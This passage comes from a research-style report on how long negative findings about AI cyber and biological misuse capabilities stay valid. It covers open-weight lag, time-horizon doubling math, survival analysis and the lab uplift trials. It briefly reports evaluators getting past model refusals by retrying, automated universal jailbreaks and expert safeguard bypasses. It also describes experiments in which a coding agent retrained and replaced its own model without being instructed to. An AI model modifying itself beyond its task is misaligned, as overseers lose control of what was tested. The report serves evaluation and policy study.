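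AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, matches open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks and to Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on cyber ranges. AISI estimated from such matches that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards barely slowed the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

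In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a later model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average it reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. CAISI (2026) also reports testing whether models could develop exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models gained it for 20 of the flaws on average.

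Kimi K3 was clearly behind the frontier, but for some claims its average mattered less than whether it could complete the range at all. The claim that no open-weight model had completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests was still accurate in June 2026 but false by late July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI then released the model's parameters.

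Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a further estimate, for the later GLM-5.3. This estimate uses Epoch AI's own index of cyber tests, so its difference from AISI's four to seven months does not show that the gap has widened. Half a year is a reasonable summary of both. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier on general tests. Outsiders can follow the spread well because developers publish the parameters and evaluators compare the models with older closed ones.

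### Systems that learn during deployment

After any of these changes, testers can still say which model the old result described, because the parameters of today's major chatbots do not change during use. Developers train a model, freeze it, test it and release it. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that instead keeps learning from its users' corrections after it passes its safety tests. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to refusals often have legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the claims that it "cannot" write an exploit and "will not" write malware may both be false, although nobody attacked it or decided to release a new version.

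A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is text that a company can delete, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single learned habit from a model's parameters. Frequent retesting would help only partly, because each result would describe the system on one day, and a system that learns from its tests might learn to pass them. Oxford AIGI suggests "drift bounds", which would require a new evaluation once a system had changed by a measurable amount from the version that testers examined. No mature method for setting these bounds exists yet.

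In January 2026, Oxford AIGI thought that learning of this kind was still some way off for frontier models. But a model in today's systems can already change after testing without a developer deciding to change it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) described controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, without being instructed to.

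### What makes a result last longer

If an attempt failed because of a physical obstacle that better advice can't remove, such as slow cell growth or the lack of a laboratory, the result may hold through several generations of models. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is slow or noisy, so a larger computing budget may also help less with laboratory work than with hacking. An agent can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, whereas a mistake in an experiment may take days to show.

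Organisations also create obstacles, for example by restricting who may use a specialised biological tool. Such a restriction works only while outsiders cannot build a substitute. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited published information.

Stronger defences keep a negative result informative for longer by making the target harder to attack. The Last Ones starts the attacker inside the network, has a route to the goal deliberately built in, has no active defenders, and does not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms. A model that completes it might still fail against a well-defended bank, and might keep failing if the bank's security improves as fast as models do. A small firm with poor security has much less reason to feel reassured. Defenders can strengthen their security in the months before open-weight models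 catch up by using the strongest closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

A claim that a model will not help with misuse stays true for longer when the model has better safeguards. AISI compared two systems released six months apart. An expert got past the biological safeguards of one in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the other. A novice would probably need far longer. Estimates in expert hours can also go out of date when attacks are automated. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

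Developers of open-weight models can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This brings the model closer to being unable to help with misuse, instead of only refusing to. AISI found that the method works for models of proteins but may not remain effective after fine-tuning.

### When successful attempts go out of date

A successful attempt can also mislead people if they keep citing it after the weakness is fixed. A company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak soon after learning of it. The attack plans that GAO investigators obtained in spring 2026 show what four chatbots allowed at the time, and the same prompts may no longer work. An exploit for a flaw in Chrome stops working on each computer that installs the fix. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies people already have, so a jailbreak keeps working on those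 copies for as long as they remain usable.

A fix usually blocks one method of attack and leaves the model's underlying ability in place. AISI has broken every system it tested, so it would be unwise to assume that blocking one jailbreak leaves no others. Successful tests of ability therefore tend to stay informative for longer than successful attacks on safeguards. A model version that has completed a task can do it under those conditions even if its safeguards change, though the next version may do worse.

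| Change | Claim it mainly undermines | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| New model | "Cannot"; sometimes "will not" | Release announcement; a repeat of the old attempt |
| Further training of the same model | "Cannot"; sometimes "will not" | A new version date, or nothing |
| Larger computing budget per task | "Cannot" | A low cap in the test method; success still rising when the test stopped |
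| Better tools around the model | "Cannot" | New agent software or published methods |
| More practised users | "Cannot", for that kind of user | Guides and courses; a new trial with experienced users |
| Weakened or removed safeguards | "Will not" | Published jailbreaks; policy changes; old requests that now succeed |
| Fall in price | "Has not happened" | Price lists; cost per success |
| Spread to open-weight models | "Will not"; "cannot", where access was restricted | Parameters online; comparisons with older closed models |
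| Learning during deployment | "Cannot" and "will not" | Possibly nothing, unless the company logs and reports the changes |
| Repair of a weakness | "This attack works" | A correction notice; a failed repeat of the attack |

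## Estimating how long a negative result will hold

People who rely on a negative result can estimate when doing so will become too risky. They can base the estimate on a guess about the average wait before the missing capability arrives, a measured trend in what models can do, or a record of how long similar claims have lasted.

### A capability that could arrive in any month

The simplest model assumes that a capability that is absent today has the same chance of arriving in every month that follows. Let p0 be the chance that the model had the capability all along and the test missed it, which Bayes' rule supplies. If the average wait for an absent capability is 1/r months, then

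P(present after t months) = 1 − (1 − p0) × e^(−rt)

Here 1 − p0 is the chance that the capability was absent on the test date, and e^(−rt) is the chance that, if absent then, it still has not arrived. Suppose a good test leaves a 2.4% chance that the capability is present, and an absent capability takes 12 months to arrive on average. After six months, the chance that it is present is 1 − 0.976 × e^(−0.5), or 41%.

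Whether 41% is acceptable depends on what someone wants to do with the result. If a is the largest chance a user will tolerate, the result expires after

t = (1/r) × ln((1 − p0) ÷ (1 − a))

A user who accepts only a 10% chance that the result no longer holds must retest after about one month, while one who accepts a 50% chance can wait eight months. The same finding can therefore be too old for a company deciding on a release but still good enough for a journalist describing what chatbots usually do.

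| Chance left by the test (p0) | Expires at 10% tolerance | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a perfect test) | 1.3 months | 3.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 2.4% | 1.0 month | 3.2 months | 8.0 months |
| 11% | On the test date | 2.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 18% | On the test date | 1.1 months | 5.9 months |

These figures assume an average wait of 12 months. A weak test may be useless to a cautious user from the start, but improving an already good test adds little. At 10% tolerance, a negative result from a perfect test holds only nine days longer than one from a test that leaves a 2.4% chance. Doubling the average wait doubles every period in the table, so the guess about the wait matters more than small improvements to a good test.

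That guess should cover every way the capability might arrive. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose a stronger model would bring the capability after 18 months on average, and better tools would bring it to the existing model after 36 months on average. The combined rate is 1/18 + 1/36 = 1/12 a month, which gives the 12-month average above. Considering only new models would overestimate the average wait by 50%.

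A constant failure rate implies that a result that has held for a year is exactly as likely to fail next month as a new one. This is a fair description of a safeguard that anyone might find a way around on any day. It describes gradual improvement in AI capabilities badly, because an AI model that is far below a dangerous level this month is unlikely to reach it next month. It also misses the jump in risk on the day a company releases a new model.

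### Distance to a threshold

Where testers can measure how far a model is from a dangerous level, they can use the distance instead:

time left = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present time horizon)

The logarithm counts how many times the time horizon must double to reach the threshold. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

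log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which this curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter. Both figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long they take the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

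A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but it may consistently solve some tasks of that length and consistently fail others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An AI that fails a task therefore tends to keep failing it until something about the system changes.

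The distance model can give a much later expiry date than the constant-rate model, even when both assume the same average wait. Suppose models need between two and six more doublings to become dangerous, every value in that range is equally likely, and a doubling takes four months. The dangerous capability will then arrive after 8 to 24 months, or 16 on average, and the chance that it is present reaches 10% after 9.6 months. With a constant rate and the same average wait, the chance reaches 10% after only 1.7 months. The extra eight months depend entirely on the assumptions that progress is steady and that the measured distance is correct.

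### How AISI's trend held up

AISI applies METR's method to its narrow cyber tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Suppose someone in late 2025 had set the threshold at eight hours, a working day. That is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings (log2(30)). In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, so reaching the threshold would take 39 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which reduces the time to 23 months and puts the date in the late summer of 2027.

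Claude Mythos Preview then solved the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt under the same cap. METR published its own measurements of Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2025 and of an early Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, so the two models were about seven months apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt without the cap.

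AISI had warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction. It had also described the eight-month doubling time as an estimated upper bound in its Frontier AI Trends Report, so 39 months was closer to the longest plausible wait than to a best guess. But the statistical checks did little to show how far off even the shorter estimate might be. Leaving out any single model moved the February doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 20 to 25 months for the whole distance. That check covers uncertainty about the old trend but does not cover whether it will continue.

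A model can solve six long tasks without reaching an eight-hour time horizon, because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to the whole suite, and failures on shorter tasks pull it down. AISI estimates a horizon of about two hours for the best models of mid-2026 at the same cap, which is 2.9 doublings above Sonnet 4.5. Over roughly nine months, that is one doubling every three months, which is faster than the February trend but much slower than one would infer from the six long tasks. So the forecast for the time horizon had not failed by mid-2026, but anyone who used the same calculation to predict that no model would complete eight-hour tasks before 2027 was wrong within about seven months. Most negative results concern particular tasks, and a model can solve some of those well before its horizon reaches their length.

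The 80% success rate may also overstate the wait for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so its 20% horizon is four times longer again. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would then have a 20% horizon of a little over four hours. It would need less than one more doubling to succeed at eight-hour tasks one time in five, which would take about four months at AISI's February rate instead of 23.

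### Errors in the distance

The time horizons of the strongest models are estimated from very few tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and more than half of the suite's task lengths are experts' estimates. In January, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that long from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31.

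AISI's suite is too easy without its token cap, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used until mid-2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart. If a doubling takes 3.6 months, uncertainty about the model's current horizon could move an expiry date by 13 months.

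The times humans take to complete tasks are uncertain even where METR measured them, because people differ and some attempts fail. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or four months at the same rate. This error cancels out of the ratio if testers timed the threshold task in the same way as the others, but not if the threshold came from somewhere else, such as an expert's guess about a real attack.

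Doublings may not be equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise smoothly for longer tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that, unlike temperature, AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of change. If that is right, "4.9 doublings from the threshold" describes a position on one test suite, and the same number on another suite may mean a very different amount of progress.

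The threshold is usually the least certain number in the formula. Nobody has shown that eight hours is the length at which cyber tasks become dangerous. AISI's narrow tasks cover only part of what a real attack requires, so a full score is not evidence of real-world harm. But because the formula uses a logarithm, a poor guess has a limited effect on the estimate. Raising the threshold from eight hours to a 40-hour working week adds 2.3 doublings, or 11 months at AISI's February rate. A user who is unsure of the threshold by a factor of five can still get a usable range of dates.

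### Errors in the rate

If the true doubling time is half the estimate, the time left is also half what was estimated. The estimates have mostly been falling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put METR's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figure for November 2026 as about 3.6 months, on tasks that are largely software.

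Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks and starting dates. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. Measuring only from 2024 gave 89 days. The table applies each rate to the same increase, from 16 minutes to eight hours.

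| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 4.9 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 39 months |
| 6.4 months | METR, software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 32 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 23 months |
| 4.3 months | METR, software tasks since 2023 | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, largely software tasks, November 2026 | 18 months |
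| 2.9 months | METR, software tasks since 2024 | 14 months |

If progress keeps speeding up, an estimate based on a constant doubling time will be too long. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 4.9 doublings that start at 4.7 months take about 19 months instead of 23. There is some evidence of a speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment, which found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, which could push the rate up further.

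A short run of strong models can also lead forecasters to overestimate the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The results can't be compared directly because the tasks changed, but the January forecast looks better than it did in March. One or two surprising models are a good reason to retest sooner, but they are too few to give a reliable new doubling time.

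### How long past claims have lasted

To avoid choosing a threshold, a researcher could collect dated statements that AI had failed at some kind of misuse, look for the first later success under comparable conditions, and calculate how long each statement held true. The nearest published figure is for AI tests in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, states that the best models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of release. Two years is probably too long for a single negative result, since models solve most of a benchmark's tasks before they reach that point. However, developers work hardest to beat the leading benchmarks, so tests that get less attention may last longer.

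Any such record will include claims that nobody has yet contradicted. If a claim has held for 18 months, we know only that its full lifetime is at least that long. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Leaving these claims out, or treating them as if they all ended on the day of the count, makes the estimated average lifetime too short.

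In an invented example, later tests contradicted six of ten claims, after 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 months. The other four still held when researchers last checked them, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. The six contradicted claims lasted nine months on average. If claims are contradicted at a constant rate, one can include the other four by dividing the total time under observation by the number of contradictions. The contradicted claims contribute 54 months and the others 60, so the estimated average lifetime is 114 ÷ 6, or 19 months, more than twice the average for the contradicted claims alone.

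The Kaplan–Meier method, standard in medicine, does this without assuming a constant rate. Each time a claim is contradicted, the method multiplies the share of claims still standing by the fraction of those under observation that survived. At four months, nine of ten claims survive. At six months, eight of the remaining nine do, which leaves 80%. One unfinished claim then drops out of the count, so when six of the remaining seven survive at eight months, the share falls to 69%. It drops below half at 12 months, which is the estimated median lifetime.

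If a negative result has not been contradicted, the time it has held should be counted only up to the last serious retest, because nobody has checked whether it held after that. For a contradicted result, the capability arrived at some point between the last failed attempt and the first reported success, so the exact date is unknown. If testers try only once a year, a claim that became false in the second month appears to have lasted twelve months.

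The choice of claims can distort the result even more. People are more likely to remember a confident claim that soon turned out to be wrong than a dull one that still holds. Suppose 20 of 100 claims fail within a year, and a researcher working from memory recalls half of the failed claims but only one in twenty of those that held. The sample will contain ten failed claims and four that held, so the first-year failure rate will look like 71% instead of 20%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the claims before looking at what happened to them, for example by taking every negative finding in the safety reports that AI companies published in a given year.

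### Carrying a trend from one field to another

Most kinds of misuse have no measured doubling time. Using the one for software instead is easiest to justify in cyber security. AISI calculated from METR's data that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The two fields share many skills, and in both an agent can usually check whether its work succeeded.

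When estimating progress in another field, it is safer to use software's doubling time than its horizon. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If models' horizon in some field is a hundredth of their horizon in software, the field is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Using the software horizon for that field would set the negative result's expiry date two years too early.

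Even the rate means little in fields where how long a task takes people does not predict how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that earlier studies found only a weak relationship between the two in video understanding and in a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In biology, AISI compares models' scores with those of experts, which gives no time horizon to extrapolate. Beating experts on written questions is a milestone, but the margin does not show how many months remain before a beginner could use the model to succeed in a laboratory.

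Trends from tasks with clear answers may also carry over poorly to messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long as those from real work inside OpenAI and Google, a gap of about five doublings. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still weaker at judgement than at coding in METR's new tests, and that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

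A negative result about planning a long, covert operation might therefore hold well past the date projected from a software trend. The same evidence is much less reassuring about breaking into a computer, because an exploit either works or does not, and an attacker can choose targets and methods that suit the model. Before applying a software trend to another field, a user can check it against two dated results from that field. If the trend predicts four doublings between them and the tests show only one, the software rate is wrong for that field.

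## Biology: trials that found little help from AI

Since early 2024, researchers have run several trials of whether AI helps people with work that could lead to a biological weapon. The best-known trials found little or no effect. The models they tested are now out of date, and later evidence has changed the explanation for at least one result.

### The studies of early 2024

Two studies appeared within a week of each other in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Plans made with a chatbot were not significantly more viable than the others. According to the news site DailyAI, they were marginally less viable, and no team produced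 a plan that would have worked.

RAND, which published the study, stated that the "existing generation" of models did not measurably change the risk of an attack. That wording limits the claim to the models of the time. Mouton, quoted by DailyAI, also warned that future models might be able to close the knowledge gap that the tested ones had not.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 100 people who worked alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each half, some people had only the internet and the others also had GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy on a 10-point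 scale. The average score was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so refusals cannot explain why their gain was small. The students used a version with safeguards, which may have held them back. Neither group's model had web browsing or other built-in tools, and sessions lasted at most five hours. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, and thought the unrestricted version might help experts find information about biological threats.

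Walsh (2024) points out that OpenAI's trial tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. Walsh also describes criticism of OpenAI's use of a statistical correction that raised the threshold for calling any difference significant. Researchers use such corrections to avoid false alarms when they make many comparisons. But the corrections also make researchers more likely to miss a real effect, which may be the more serious error in a test for dangerous capabilities.

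### The debate over California's SB 1047

Both studies were about seven months old in August 2024, when the debate over California's SB 1047 reached its final weeks. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful models responsible for preventing "critical harm", including mass casualties from a biological weapon. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a model to cause a mass-casualty event. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who also opposed the bill, told its author in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models.

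Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that the bill had a "lack of evidentiary basis". They cited neither RAND's study nor OpenAI's. They argued partly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill depended on were significantly underdeveloped. This is a good reason to doubt that developers could reliably show a model to be dangerous or safe. But it is also a reason for caution about tests that find no danger, so it does not support the view that the risk was small.

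NetChoice's point was true, but it showed only that the harm had not happened. The 2024 studies would have been more relevant evidence because they tested how much models helped, though only with planning and written answers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, a later and narrower bill, quotes his call for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The two studies could not show whether AI was becoming more helpful, or how quickly, because each measured one generation of models once and they used different tasks and scoring.

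### What changed in 2025

In April 2025, fifteen months after the two studies, researchers published the test of troubleshooting questions on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists. The result undermined one reason for expecting new models to produce the same results as the old ones, which was that models knew less than an expert. It did not contradict either study, since both had tested older models and different skills.

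In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone trying to make a weapon, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one factor in the decision was a company trial in which the model notably improved novices' performance on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon.

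Zhang and colleagues add that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. A trial that small is poor evidence that a model is harmless, but it can be a good reason to stop relying on an earlier finding that a model could not help. Anthropic's decision required only a reason to stop relying on such a finding, not evidence that the model was harmless.

### The laboratory trial

The trial of 153 novices that began in June 2025 tested whether the models' knowledge helps people do practical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and chatbots without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received a four-hour introduction to chatbots before learning their group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions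 in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received goals but no instructions. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The trial used only low-risk biological materials.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

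Active Site also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was significant in the full sample. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and this comparison excludes people who dropped out. The result is reasonable evidence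 of some help with one task, but it needs confirmation.

When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of assembling DNA. This suggests that AI helped people get further even when they did not finish. But the steps are not independent evidence, because people must complete the early steps of a task to reach the later ones. A few capable people could therefore put their group ahead at several steps in a row.

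After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model allows tasks to differ in difficulty and people to differ in skill, and it uses AI's effect on each task to help estimate AI's effect on the others. They estimate that AI multiplied the rate of completing all three core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

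If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the first interval implies that between 4.5% and 15.5% of people with AI would complete the core tasks. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. They are strong evidence against a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models for people like these.

The trial did not test everything a real project would require, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, partly because the models could be more useful with better tools and more practised users.

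### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but their participants worked only at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, both with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical training and programming experience did longer tasks, and most of them did only one. The study covered eight sets of biology tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

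AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The gain was large by either measure, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

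The novices scored higher with AI on seven of the eight sets. On the virology troubleshooting test, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison does not show how they would have scored with more time.

On the remaining set, both groups scored between 53% and 59%, with the AI group slightly behind. Everyone in that part of the study received a published paper covering the main method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a chatbot. Uplift depends on what people already have, so a negative result can come from a weak model or from good material in the comparison group.

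The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices must have ignored good advice, asked poor questions or changed correct answers.

The models' safeguards appear to have done little to stop participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is based on what participants wrote about their experience, so it does not show how often models refused. But it does not support the claim that the models of mid-2025 would not help.

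### How forecasters reacted

The laboratory result surprised people partly because the written tests had led them to expect more. Before the result was known, Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%. The virologists knew the work best but were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for beginners.

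Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question counted any human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage.

Their forecasts of future trials changed more. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 with newer models and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The 2026 figure looks low, because Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate implies a success rate of about 8.7% with the models of mid-2025 (1.32 × 6.6%), and there is little reason to expect stronger models to do worse. The forecasters seem to have relied too heavily on the observed 5.2%, which came from only four successes.

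The forecasters also agreed closely with one another. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, and in a group of 77 people, a rate in that range requires exactly five successes. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, a repeat would produce five successes less than one time in five, so a result outside the range would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the models.

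Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a positive result would change their risk estimates. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thus considered the trial relevant to real danger, but thought a fivefold gain in novices' success would only about double the risk.

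### Plans that could not have worked

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND published a new analysis of why so few people with AI had succeeded. They examined the task of assembling DNA. Before starting any laboratory work, people have to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they can do entirely at a computer.

In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. Nearly everyone who requested materials appeared to have a good plan, and most of them seemed to fail because they lacked hands-on skill.

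But many people had requested other materials along with the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong combination, including the four originally counted as wrong. Another four had chosen the right materials but the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

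| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Requested materials, but their final plan could not have worked | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Some of the 31 faulty plans came from the models, which often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models frequently suggested the wrong materials for this task. People with AI made their first request sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to make a correct one. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better.

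The 41% is an upper estimate of how well the others would have done with a workable plan, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful or more skilled in the laboratory. It covers only the AI group, so it does not measure how much AI helped. Still, the original 21% understated hands-on success, because nearly half of the people it counted had no chance of succeeding.

### Hands-on skill or weak models

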